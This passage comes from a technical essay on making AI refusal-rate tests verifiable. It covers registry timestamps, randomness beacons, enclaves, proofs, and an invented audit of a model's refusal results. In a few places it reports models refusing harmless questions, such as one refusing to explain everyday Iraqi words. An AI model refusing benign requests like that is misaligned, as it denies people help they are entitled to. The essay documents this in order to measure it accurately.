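It is less clear whether independent witnesses already protect Rekor v2. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, the announcement of an early version, listed witnessing as not yet implemented, while NVIDIA describes it as part of the design. Readers can check for this protection by looking for witness signatures in the receipt.

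### Anchoring in a blockchain

OpenTimestamps is a free system that uses the Bitcoin blockchain as its public record. Its servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in a Merkle tree and put the root into a single Bitcoin transaction. Each user's receipt contains the hashes needed to compute that root from their file. The transaction normally enters a block within a few hours, and the user can then complete the receipt so that it points to the block.

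The time comes from the block's header, which is written by the miner who created the block. Bitcoin's rules require it to be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, and other computers on the network reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. Since a new block appears about every ten minutes, a miner could usually set the time back by about an hour. Backdating it by days would require rebuilding the chain from that point, with more computing power than all the other miners combined.

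A precision of an hour or two is good enough if the run starts the next day. It is too coarse if the evaluator registers a public probe set and runs it twenty minutes later so that the developer has no time to react. A signed token would suit that case better.

### OSF and AsPredicted

Researchers in psychology and medicine mostly use registries that record a plan's date in their own database. The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, makes a read-only copy of a plan and its attached files. The researcher can keep the copy private for up to four years. If they withdraw it, a public notice stays in its place. AsPredicted, run by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Credibility Lab, has researchers answer a short list of questions and produces a dated PDF, which they can keep private indefinitely.

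On either site, an evaluator can paste the file's 64-character hash into the form instead of uploading the probes, so the registration records the commitment without revealing them.

Readers have to trust the platform for the date because they cannot verify it independently. In principle, an administrator or an intruder could change the database. This seems unlikely to matter for most refusal tests, since the platform has no stake in whether Heron 2 refuses 8% or 12% of household questions. These registries are also much easier to use than a token or an inclusion proof. A journalist can follow a link and read the date, but few journalists will install software to verify a signature.

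The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Who the reader must trust | Precision | What survives if the service closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in a file or git commit | The evaluator | To the second, but with no value as outside evidence | The file or repository |
| Host's record of an upload | The host | Seconds | Only copies saved elsewhere, such as in GH Archive |
| RFC 3161 token | The authority, and the security of its key | Usually a second or so | The token, if someone also saved the authority's certificates |
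| Transparency log | The operator, or enough of the witnesses; for Rekor v2, also a timestamp authority | Exact for the order of entries; clock time depends on the token | A saved entry with its proof and signed tree head |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin miners as a group | An hour or two | A completed receipt, as long as copies of the blockchain exist |
| OSF or AsPredicted | The platform's staff and security | A day or better | Whatever the platform or others have archived |

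Someone registering a probe set can date it in more than one way. The evaluator of Heron 2 could put the hash on OSF, where anyone can find it, and attach an RFC 3161 token and an OpenTimestamps receipt for readers who don't want to rely on OSF. This would take a few minutes, and anyone trying to cheat would have to falsify all three dates.

A receipt can become less trustworthy over time, because certificates expire and a signature method that is safe now may not be safe in 2036. Before that happens, the evaluator can have an authority timestamp the receipt itself, which shows that it existed before anyone could have forged it.

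### A worked example: PRML and its registry

PRML, the plan format behind the falsify tool, combines a hash, a token and a log entry in one receipt. The evaluator first writes a manifest, a short file with nine fields that include the measure, the pass mark, the hash of the dataset and the random seed. falsify fills in an identifier and a creation time, but the time comes from the evaluator's own clock, so it is not evidence of when the manifest was written.

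The falsify tool locks the manifest by converting it to its agreed form and computing its hash. A second command sends the manifest, or only its hash if the plan is sealed, to a public registry. The registry obtains an RFC 3161 token and a Rekor v2 entry, and falsify saves both next to the manifest.

Anyone with the manifest and the receipt can then check the date offline. The software recomputes the hash, checks the token against the root certificate of Sigstore's timestamp authority, and checks the log entry using its inclusion proof and signed tree head. In the documented example, the token is dated 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026 and the log entry is number 76,716,892. The reader does not have to trust the registry, which falsify describes as an index, not a timestamping authority.

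The token and the log entry are not fully independent, because both depend on Sigstore. The log entry has no timestamp of its own, so the date depends on one authority's key. The entry would still be useful if someone stole that key, because the thief could sign a token for any date in August but could not place an entry among August's entries without the log operator's help. The example shows no witness signatures, so an evaluator who expects a serious dispute should add a token from a different authority.

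falsify's documentation also links to a finished test of SynthID-Text, a method for marking text as written by AI. The team fixed six pass marks and timestamped them on 11 October 2026, by its own account before the main run. Eight of the twelve outcomes met the marks and four did not. Reporting the four failures is a good sign, although the receipt shows only that the marks existed by that date.

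### The adapter for refusal tests

Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The falsify project offers an adapter for it. In the adapter's example, the evaluator registers the claim that a model will refuse at least 95% of 500 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. After the run, the adapter reads Inspect's log and returns one of four codes: pass, fail, tampering, or a missing or unreadable log.

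The example, from version 0.1.2 of May 2026, leaves two gaps that an evaluator would have to fill. It computes a hash but does not send it to a timestamp authority, and the user types in the registration time when checking the log. Without a separate timestamp, the evaluator again controls the date.

The example manifest also lacks two entries that a refusal test needs, the system prompt and the rules for which responses count as refusals. It lists only the measure's name, the pass mark, the dataset and its hash, the model version, the number of prompts, the seed and the Inspect task name. An evaluator could therefore change the scorer without changing any of these fields. To prevent this, they could pack the probes, the settings and the scorer's instructions into one archive and register its hash as the dataset hash.

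The hash printed in the example begins like that of an empty file, so it is presumably a placeholder.

According to its documentation, the adapter does not require users to publish every claim they register, so preventing selective reporting is left to a registry's rules.

### How far to rely on PRML

PRML had few outside users in late 2026. In May, the project used its own method to register a prediction that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days. None did, and the project published the failure. In its November documentation, the project notes that PRML is listed in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools and on the UK institute's page of Inspect extensions, but that such listings don't show adoption or endorsement. No one had yet produced an independent implementation.

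In late August, the project was still asking for $5,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, to pay for an independent security review of how it records commitments. Neither the status notes nor the list of outside references in the November documentation mentions a completed review. The project also sought $3,000 for work aimed at keeping receipts verifiable in 2036, after the services and keys have changed. An evaluator who uses the registry now should save the certificates and public keys along with the receipt.

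Öztürk will put the project into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses PRML, or builds the format into an evaluation framework as an option. The page earlier gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and listed adoption by a framework as the only test. Öztürk disclosed both changes and said they were already in the project's internal records. Outsiders have to trust him on this, although PRML is meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

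The appeal reports an assurance firm's objection that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Öztürk calls this the strongest objection he has received. It seems right for private work, where the client has a copy of the plan and can vouch for its date. Anyone who publishes a refusal rate must also convince people who had no part in the agreement, and an outside timestamp is more useful to them. But any RFC 3161 authority or OSF can provide one without PRML. PRML adds a way for software to check the plan and the pass mark automatically, which is convenient but not necessary for a sound registration.

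### Certificates for scores

Some evaluators publish hashes for a different purpose. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) presents Iraq's national benchmark for language models, which has 340 questions on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic life. The benchmark's platform issues a SHA-256 certificate for every run it imports, so that anyone can confirm that nobody has altered the published score. After finding that technical failures had spoiled two published runs, the team publicly withdrew them and kept their certificates on display, marked as revoked.

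The platform creates the certificate after the run, so the certificate cannot show when the team fixed the questions or whether anyone changed them after seeing a model's answers. The platform also runs the page that checks certificates, so readers must trust the platform even when they use a certificate only as evidence of the score. If someone replaced a score and its certificate together, a reader could detect this only with an earlier copy.

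The missing date matters for one of Mizan's findings. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report that a version of the newest model family with stricter safeguards refused harmless questions about what everyday Iraqi words mean. They say they froze the question bank before the evaluation, and there is no sign that they chose questions to produce refusals. But a sceptical developer could ask for evidence, and a certificate for the score would not provide it. A timestamp on the question file from before the models' release would have shown that the team wrote the questions before the public could use those models.

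## Showing that the model was run after the commitment

The Heron 2 evaluator can now show that the record existed by a certain time, but still needs evidence that the run came later and that there was no earlier run. Many methods support only one of these claims, or neither.

### A model that did not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues get evidence for both claims by registering before the model comes out. Their protocol has four steps:

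1. Tune the prompts, settings and analysis on models that are already available.
2. Register the finished plan, with a rule that defines which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
4. Run the plan on that model without changes.

The rule in step 2 has to let a stranger decide whether any new release qualifies, which is hard because companies keep adding and retiring product lines. Thomas and colleagues chose general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and special-purpose versions. They would also discard a model if more than half of its outputs were unusable. An evaluator would need to change that last rule for a refusal test. Refusals count as unusable outputs in a labelling study, so the unchanged rule would discard the models that refuse most.

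They tried the protocol on 20 models, 14 released before their own registration and six after. They wrote 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt wording and settings, and ran them on two classification tasks with known answers. In one task, the model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the other, the model read food diaries for two consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories, which was the later day about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

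In the review task, 17 of the 23 manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next model released. In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed. Seven configurations gave a false result on the last model before the registration, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify afterwards. The failure rate was at least 60% when a simulated cheat picked the most promising configuration, and at least 50% within any single company's models.

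The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the 44 manipulations may have worked by luck the first time. Twelve of them (27%) worked a second time, close to the 31% chance that a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100. In the review task, some effect does seem to have carried over from one model to the next. By a count of the paper's table, 23 of the 197 usable combinations of model and configuration (12%) reached the 3% mark, but 6 of those 23 (26%) reached it again on the next model.

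Neither task measured refusals, which may carry over more from one model to the next. In RefusalBench's system-prompt test, both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, which suggests that models from one developer can refuse many of the same things, at least on sensitive topics. If an evaluator picked probes that Heron 2 refuses and registered them for Heron 3, much of the inflation might remain. Piloting the probes on another company's models reduces this risk.

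Waiting for a new model without registering gives much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search the configurations could have found one. The median wait was only 10.3 days because a release from any of four companies would end it. An evaluator who needs the next Heron may wait for months and should keep the probes sealed in the meantime.

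The argument fails for anyone with early access. Members of the public can have early access without knowing it, since companies have tried out unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. The team should state in the registration whether any member has early access to an eligible model, and again in the final report, because access may begin after registration.

A company can release old weights under a new name, so a model's release date doesn't prove that its weights are new. For example, a company might offer "Heron 3 Preview" in October and release the same weights as "Heron 3" in December. Somebody who registers probes in November could point to the December release date, but could have already run every probe on the preview. The eligibility rule should therefore count a model as released when the public can first use it under any name. Because companies also change the weights behind an existing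 name, the rule should require a dated version.

### Public randomness

For a model that is already on the market, the evaluator can use a *randomness beacon* to pick the probes at random after the registration. A beacon is a public service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals, and nobody can predict the value beforehand. NIST has run one that issues a value every minute.

The evaluator writes 1,000 probes and registers all of them, along with which future beacon value it will use, for example the first one after noon on 9 October. When that value appears, the evaluator joins it to each probe's number, hashes each result, sorts the 1,000 hashes and runs the 100 probes with the lowest hashes. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same 100 probes.

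The beacon draw stops the evaluator from choosing within the pool, but an evaluator who runs the model first can still rig the pool itself. Someone who could privately try 300 prompts to prepare a set of 100 can try 3,000 to prepare a pool of 1,000. If the model refuses 450 of the 3,000, or 15%, the evaluator registers 380 of the refused prompts and 620 of the answered ones. The beacon then picks 100 of these at random, and the expected refusal rate is 38%, though the draw may move the result by a few points either way. This takes ten times as many queries as cheating without a beacon, but on most services they still cost little.

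The draw also doesn't prove that the model was run on Wednesday. The evaluator already has answers to all 1,000 probes and could report Monday's answers to the 100 that were drawn.

The random value has to come from a source outside the evaluator's control. If the evaluator used the commitment's own hash to pick the probes, they could change the salt, look at the resulting selection and try again. This is called *grinding*. If the model refuses prompts in the pool 10% of the time, the selection with the most refusals out of 1,000 attempts would have a refusal rate of about 20%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses random checks to verify a language model's computation, includes an experiment on grinding. Its main runs drew the checks without a beacon, and it separately reports control runs that used one. The registration must also name exactly one beacon value, because otherwise the evaluator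 can wait for a value that gives a convenient selection.

A beacon can help show that the model was run after the commitment if the evaluator has a copy of the model. At a temperature above zero, a number called the seed determines which words the model picks. The evaluator can register a rule that takes the seed from a future beacon value. Nobody could have produced those exact responses before the value was published. Anyone else with the model can rerun the probes with the same seed and compare the wording. The comparison requires the server setting that keeps batches from affecting the arithmetic. The method doesn't show whether the evaluator had already run the same probes with other seeds.

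### The provider's records

The company that hosts the model knows when each request arrived. It could sign each response together with the prompt, the model version and the time, and the evaluator could publish the signed responses. An ordinary encrypted web connection assures the evaluator that a response came from the company, but it doesn't prove this to outsiders, because both ends hold the same secret key and either could have written the messages.

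The strength of a signature as evidence depends on who doubts the result. If Heron 2's developer disputes the 8.7%, it can hardly reject its own signature. If the developer paid for the test and likes the result, other readers have to trust that it did not take answers the model gave on Monday and sign them with Wednesday's date.

Signed responses support only the later-run claim, because an evaluator can leave out the responses from Monday. A complete record of the evaluator's account is stronger evidence because it would include any earlier queries from that account. For Heron 2, the record should show the question about the capital of France on 6 October, then nothing until the 500 registered queries. It would not show queries made from a second account.

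*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log that could in principle go further. SCITT, which the IETF published in June 2026, is an architecture for public logs of signed statements. The provider would log each request as soon as it arrives, before any safety check, recording the time and a SHA-256 hash of the prompt but not the prompt itself. A second entry would record whether the system refused, produced an output or failed. The provider would sign both entries and should send them to an outside transparency log, which returns receipts. Every logged request should have exactly one outcome, so an auditor can notice if a result is missing.

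The proposal is at an early stage. Kamimura posted the current version, 04, on the IETF's site on 24 October 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft. No IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 27 April 2027. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the organisation that publishes the draft, and nobody has assessed that organisation's proof of concept against it.

Kamimura wants auditors to be able to check whether providers enforce their policies and does not discuss preregistration, but the same log could also expose a run made before the commitment. Once the evaluator reveals the probes, anyone allowed to search the log can hash each one and look for its first appearance. If the evaluator registered on Tuesday and the log's receipt for the same prompt is dated Monday, somebody had already sent it to the model, because the receipt shows that the provider had the prompt no later than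 Monday. Receipts are less useful for showing that a run came after the commitment, since a provider can log a request long after receiving it. Kamimura's suggestions for a basic deployment include registering entries once a day.

The search works only for identical text. An evaluator could try "Which cleaners must I never mix with bleach?" on Monday and register "Which cleaning products should I never mix with bleach?" on Tuesday, and the search would miss the earlier run because the two hashes would not match. The search can also produce false alarms, because other people ask about bleach too. One early match is therefore weak evidence, but 100 early matches in the registered order would be hard to explain innocently.

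A search across all of a provider's accounts would catch an evaluator who used a second account, but it would miss a run on another cloud service that hosts the same model and keeps its own log. As Kamimura acknowledges, it would also miss requests that the provider never logged.

Privacy concerns may rule out such a wide search anyway. The prompt hashes have no salt, so anyone who could search freely could test whether somebody had asked about a particular illness or person. Kamimura suggests limiting who may search, how often they may do so, and how long the provider keeps the entries. A provider that follows this advice might let evaluators search only their own accounts, and an evaluator could then hide a run by using a second account.

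### Different people for writing and running

An evaluator can also divide the work so that no single person can cheat. A writer drafts the probes and registers them sealed. Once the registry has dated the commitment, the writer passes the probes to a runner at another organisation, who sends them to the model and publishes the result. Before the handover, the runner has access to the model but not the probes. The writer should not have access to the model during that time.

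If a second party runs the model and vouches for the date, that is good evidence that the run came after the commitment, because the second party has its own reputation to protect. The runner should agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they are. Otherwise the writer could commission several runs and keep the best.

This arrangement supports the claim that there was no earlier run only if the writer could not access the model. Before a release, the developer controls who has access and can keep the writer out. After the release, anyone can open an account in a few minutes, so readers have to take the writer's word that they had no access, much as they do for the line about earlier contact in the Heron 2 record.

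Using more writers reduces the reliance on any one writer's promise not to run the model beforehand. If four people each contribute 25 probes and one of them secretly picks only questions that the model refuses, a true refusal rate of 10% will be measured as 32.5%. With 20 writers contributing five probes each, one cheat can raise the measured rate only to 14.5%. This works only if the other writers are honest and work separately, and probes from so many people will be less uniform.

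### Attested hardware

A chip can do part of the runner's job. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a hash of the software loaded into the enclave, and others check the signature against the chip maker's keys.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to run safety benchmarks like this when the model's provider and the auditor do not trust each other. The provider uploads the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test questions and scoring code. Neither can see the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions. The statement then goes into a transparency log. If the hash of the questions matches an earlier registration,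 readers know that the result came from the registered probes and that nobody changed 31 refusals to 38 afterwards.

The signed statement doesn't by itself show when the run began. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual way to prevent an old statement from being passed off as new. Whoever checks the enclave supplies a challenge value, which the chip includes in the signed statement. For a registered test, the value could come from a beacon after the registration. The enclave's software must also not start until it receives the value, because otherwise it could finish the test first and add the value at the end. Schnabl and colleagues omit replay protection from the protocols they print, so anyone who builds on their design has to add it.

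Attestation with a fresh challenge strongly supports the claim that the model was run after the commitment, for readers who trust the chip maker. It provides no evidence that the model wasn't also run earlier, since the evaluator could have tried the probes the day before in another enclave or through an ordinary account.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues stored the model's numbers at 4 bits each to fit it into memory. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a graphics processor. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives 21.7, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

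Cost is a minor concern for a test the size of Heron 2's. Its 500 responses can contain at most 750,000 tokens, which would cost about $44 to generate in the enclave. But responses of that length would take almost five days to generate there, compared with about an hour on the graphics processor. The compression is a bigger problem, because a compressed model may refuse different requests from the model that customers use.

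Newer hardware removes much of this difficulty. Schnabl and colleagues expected perhaps a fivefold overhead with suitable GPUs, but noted that these could not yet work together on one model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which several GPUs can do so over encrypted links. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the loss of throughput on a single GPU was fairly stable, which makes it easier to plan for.

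The provider still has to agree to load the model into an enclave. Without that cooperation, an outside evaluator could run the query program in an enclave instead. The program would send the registered probes to the provider's public service and sign the responses, so readers would not have to trust the evaluator's logs, but they would not learn which model the service used.

### Cryptographic proofs of an evaluation

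A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a computation gave a certain output without revealing its private inputs, and readers don't have to trust any chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, then publishes the output for each test item with a proof that a model with that hash produced it. The weights stay secret. A customer can later ask for another proof to check that the provider is still using the same model.

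The largest language model they tested had 250,000 parameters, and one proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). A model of this kind needs a separate proof for every token it generates. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a model of about the same size.

Newer systems can handle larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects developers' own figures for several of them. *Sable* (2026) reports its time per parameter and token, which works out at about 0.02 seconds a token for a model with 32 billion parameters. The last column of the table applies each figure to 750,000 tokens, the most that the Heron 2 test could produce.

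| System and source | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token | Time for 750,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 66 years |
| DeepProve, from Xia and colleagues | 124 million | 0.34 s | 3 days |
| zkLLM, from Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 0.39 s | 3.4 days |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 0.015–0.024 s | 3–5 hours |
| A company's blog post, from Xia and colleagues | 31 billion | 0.019 s | 4 hours |

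These rows are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. Nobody has peer-reviewed the blog post, and the 66-year figure is for one machine working alone. *Sable* also does not hide the weights, which makes it less useful here because readers who are allowed to see the weights can often run the model themselves. Still, proving a test of this size now looks feasible for a mid-sized model if its owner cooperates.

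Such a proof, however, supports neither claim about timing. It establishes that a particular model gives a particular output for a particular prompt, but not when the model was run. South and colleagues recommend returning the answer first and computing the proof later, to avoid delays. An evaluator could have known all the answers for weeks before registering the prompts. The proof can rule out tampering with the responses, which a registration cannot do.

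### Checking which model answered

Even if the dates show that a run followed the commitment, it may have used the wrong model. A provider may serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises without saying so, or recognise an evaluator's account and send its requests to a version that refuses less. Full proofs would expose this, but researchers have also developed checks that need less computation.

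*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a computation in a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and tests whether each value on it follows from the values before it. This cuts the provider's extra computing time from minutes to milliseconds. On Llama-2-7B and a set of image classifiers, the check reliably caught models that behaved very differently from the advertised one. The guarantee covers only such models. A version of Heron 2 trained to answer ten more household questions might be too similar to the original for it to apply. *Seal, Then Sample* also checks random parts of a computation, and its largest test was a single run of a model with 70 billion parameters.

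Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, closes a loophole in an older method. In that method, the checker asked for evidence after receiving the response, so a provider could serve customers from a cheap model and produce the evidence with the advertised one. Liu's provider has to commit earlier:

1. While the model writes its response, a public analysis tool breaks its internal activity at each position into recognisable features, and the provider records the 32 strongest.
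2. The provider puts these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root together with the response.
3. The checker picks random positions, and the provider opens them.
4. The checker compares the opened records with a public library of 96 reference patterns and rejects the response if they differ too much.

Liu tested this on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The check rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the real model's features. The extra work slowed the provider by at most 2.1% when it handled 32 requests at a time, and by 18.5% when it handled one.

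A provider can still beat the check by running both models, sending the customer one model's response and committing to the other's features. Liu argues that this takes about 97% of the time of honest service, so the provider has almost nothing to gain. That argument works for a company that wants to save money, but one that wants a better refusal rate would gladly pay to run a second model during a test of 500 queries.

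Liu's commitment covers the model's name, the prompt, the response and a one-time number, but does not include a time. The check therefore supports neither timing claim unless the checker can choose the one-time number after the registration. Even then, it is evidence only about the later run.

### How the evidence bears on each claim

| Evidence | Later-run claim | No-earlier-run claim |
|---|---|---|
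| Model released after the registration | Supports it, if the evaluator had no early access and the weights were new | Supports it, under the same conditions |
| Beacon picks probes from a registered pool | Does not support it, because the answers may be old | Does not support it |
| Beacon sets the seed for a model that others can rerun | Supports it | Does not support it |
| Responses signed by the provider | Supports it, if readers trust the provider's clock and honesty | Does not support it |
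| Complete record of one account | Supports it, under the same condition | Supports it for that account only |
| Search for each prompt's first appearance in a provider's log | Weak support, because the provider may log late | Supports it for identical wording on that provider's service |
| Separate writer and runner | Supports it, if the runner is honest | Supports it only if something really kept the writer from the model |
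| Attested run with a fresh challenge value | Supports it, if readers trust the chip maker | Does not support it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the results | Does not support it | Does not support it |
| Check on which model answered | Does not support it without a fresh value from the checker | Does not support it |

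## Checking a registered result

A registration is of little use unless somebody compares it with the published result. The checker may be the developer, a journalist or a rival evaluator, and needs the opened files, the receipt, the responses and the scorer. The checks go in this order:

1. Recompute the hash of every opened file and compare it with the registered one.
2. Verify the date on the receipt.
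3. Search for other registrations by the same evaluator.
4. Count the responses against the number of probes times the number of trials.
5. Examine the evidence for when the run took place.
6. Rescore the responses with the frozen scorer.
7. Compare the report with the record, entry by entry, and read every amendment.

The first two take minutes, and if either fails there may be no registered result left to check.

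In an invented audit, an evaluator called Brightwater reports that a model named Osprey 3 refused 8.9% of harmless questions about medicines. The developer had claimed a rate below 10%, and under Brightwater's sealed record, the claim passes if the measured rate is below that figure. The record lists 100 probes and five trials of each, which should produce 500 responses. Brightwater has published 470, of which 42 are refusals.

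### The file, the date and the other registrations

The hash of Brightwater's probe file does not match at first. The checker notices Windows line endings in the downloaded copy, asks for the original bytes and gets a match. A mismatch resolved this way is a file-handling error. If an evaluator cannot produce any file with the registered hash, the checker cannot tell what changed, because nobody can recover the old file from its hash. The result then counts as unregistered, whether the evaluator lost the file or swapped a probe.

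A receipt dated after the first query is a more serious problem. If the gap is a whole number of hours, the checker should look for a time zone error. Otherwise, the evaluator either forgot to register in time or waited to see the first answers before registering, and the checker cannot tell which from the dates alone.

The search for other registrations should cover the organisation, its staff and the model's name. For Brightwater, the search finds only this registration. If it had also found nine sealed entries from the same week, the checker would have reason to ask what they contain. They might belong to unrelated projects, and the evaluator could show this by letting the checker read them in confidence.

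### Thirty missing responses

With r refusals among n published responses, and N responses expected, the refusal rate for the full run must lie between these limits:

lowest rate = r / N

highest rate = (r + N − n) / N

The lower limit counts every missing response as an answer and the upper limit counts every one as a refusal.

| Treatment of the missing 30 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 42/470 = 8.9% |
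| Count them all as answers | 42/500 = 8.4% |
| Count them all as refusals | 72/500 = 14.4% |

If eight of the 30 missing responses were refusals, the refusal rate would reach 10% and the claim would fail. Suppose responses went missing independently and at random, and refusals were as common among them as among the published responses. The chance of eight or more refusals would then be about four in 1,000, so random losses are unlikely to overturn the claim. The positions of the gaps usually help show whether the losses were random.

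| Where the gaps are | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The last 30 queries of the fifth round | The run stopped early, perhaps because the account ran out of credit. The stopping rule should cover this. |
| Scattered, each with a server error in the log | Ordinary technical failures |
| All five responses to six probes | Somebody removed whole probes |
| Scattered, with no errors in the log, mostly on probes that the model refused in other trials | Somebody deleted refusals |

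The last pattern is the most damaging. If the 30 gaps fall on 30 different probes, and the 120 remaining responses to those probes include 38 of the 42 refusals, random failure is a very poor explanation. The gaps could still be innocent if the provider's filter sometimes returns an error instead of a notice, so the checker needs the error log before accusing anyone.

The checker should also confirm that each probe has exactly one response for each trial, because 30 duplicates would bring an incomplete set of 470 responses up to the expected 500. More than 500 responses may mean that the query program retried some probes and kept both attempts.

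Brightwater's file is missing all five responses to six probes. The checker has the wording of those probes, so they send each one five times to the same dated version of Osprey 3 and get 22 refusals. Adding these to the 42 published refusals gives 64/500, or 12.8%. This is only an estimate because it combines two runs, but it makes a rate below 10% hard to defend.

### The run, the labels and the amendments

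Brightwater's only evidence for the date of the run is a log from its own computer, which it could have forged. A careless forger may still leave signs. Queries dated before the registration could have an innocent explanation, such as a debugging run left in the file. A log showing 500 queries in 40 seconds, from a service that accepts 60 a minute, is harder to explain without forgery.

To rescore, the checker needs the individual responses, but evaluators often withhold them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found that none of the 16 claims it audited came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks in question, and five reported too little for any numerical check. The checker should compare labels one by one, because two sets of responses can have equal totals but different results on individual items. The same paper compared compressed models with their originals 1,707 times. The two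 scores were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right.

Rescoring Brightwater's responses gives 42 refusals again, although four labels have changed, two in each direction. This looks like the ordinary inconsistency of a judging model. If all four had changed from "answer" in the published file to "refusal" in the new one, the checker should first ask whether the judging model's provider had updated it, and then whether somebody had edited the labels or the scorer's instructions. *ERC-8412*, a proposal posted on an Ethereum developers' forum, notes that anyone who keeps a grading rubric in a prompt can edit it without trace after seeing the output. The registered hash of the instructions makes such an edit detectable if the checker rescores with the registered copy.

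The last check explains the missing 30. Brightwater's record allows no exclusions, but according to a footnote in its report, the team removed six "ambiguous" probes. The footnote has no date and does not state whether anyone had read the responses. Disclosing the removal counts in Brightwater's favour, and the six probes may well be ambiguous. But Brightwater had committed to a rate over all 100 probes, and by that rule the report does not support the developer's claim.

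The checker should publish a list of the checks performed along with the verdict. *VTL* (2026), a draft internet standard for verifiable records, requires every result of its own checks to state its scope, and does not allow a narrow check to support claims about records that nobody opened. If the checker recomputed the hashes but never saw the responses, a verdict of "verified" would mislead readers.

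### Ten sealed sets and one opening

A result can pass every check on its own files and still mislead. Suppose Brightwater had registered ten sealed sets on Monday, run them all on Tuesday and opened only the one with the rate it liked best. The ten rates would differ by chance alone, as with the best of twenty sets, and Brightwater could widen the differences by filling some sets with mild questions and others with sensitive ones. The opened file would still match its hash, the date would be right, all 500 responses would be there, and the run would have taken place after the registration.

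The same trick works with predictions. An evaluator could register ten sealed forecasts of the refusal rate, one for 0–10%, one for 10–20% and so on, then reveal only the one that came true.

A researcher can register many claims and publish only the favourable ones. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this *overissuing* and notes that reviewers and editors can hardly detect it without knowing everything the researcher has registered. PRML, the plan format used by falsify, doesn't prevent it, according to the instructions for its JavaScript version, copied in Pkg Stats' *falsify-js*.

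The evidence is in the other nine sets, so more cryptography on the opened one will not help. A registry can make those nine visible by setting rules about who may register and what must happen afterwards.

| Rule | What it does | Effect on the ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The registry checks who is registering and puts the name on the receipt | All ten appear under Brightwater's name |
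| Numbered series | The registry gives each evaluator's registrations consecutive numbers | A reader who receives number 7 knows that there were six before it |
| Opening deadline | The evaluator must open each set by a date fixed at registration | Brightwater cannot keep the other nine sealed indefinitely |
| Public list of unopened commitments | The registry shows every set that is still sealed or overdue | Anyone can count the nine |
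| Report of abandonment | An evaluator who drops a study must explain why and state whether any probes had been run | Brightwater has to disclose the nine results or lie about them |

The registry should timestamp the name and number together with the hash, so that nobody can alter them later. Each entry also needs a public label naming the model and the subject of the probes. Without one, Brightwater could say the other nine sets were unrelated to Osprey 3. If probes are too hazardous to publish, the evaluator can meet the deadline by opening them to the reviewer named in the registration.

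There is some evidence that deadlines for opening registrations work. The Open Science Framework opens private registrations after four years, whether or not the researcher has published anything. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* examined 169 of the studies registered there up to November 2017. At least four years later, researchers had publicly shared 104 of them (61.5%). The paper estimates that 58% of all 9,172 registered studies were public, and concludes that the forced opening substantially increases the number that other scientists learn about.

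A four-year deadline would be far too long for a refusal test, because the model might be off the market by then. Ninety days after the planned end of the run seems more sensible. A short deadline can also make a failure public while people still care about it. When sk8ordie84, who created PRML, registered a prediction about outside contributors, he included a public date for the result. The prediction failed, and in *Lock #2* (2026) he credits this arrangement with preventing him from quietly reframing the outcome.

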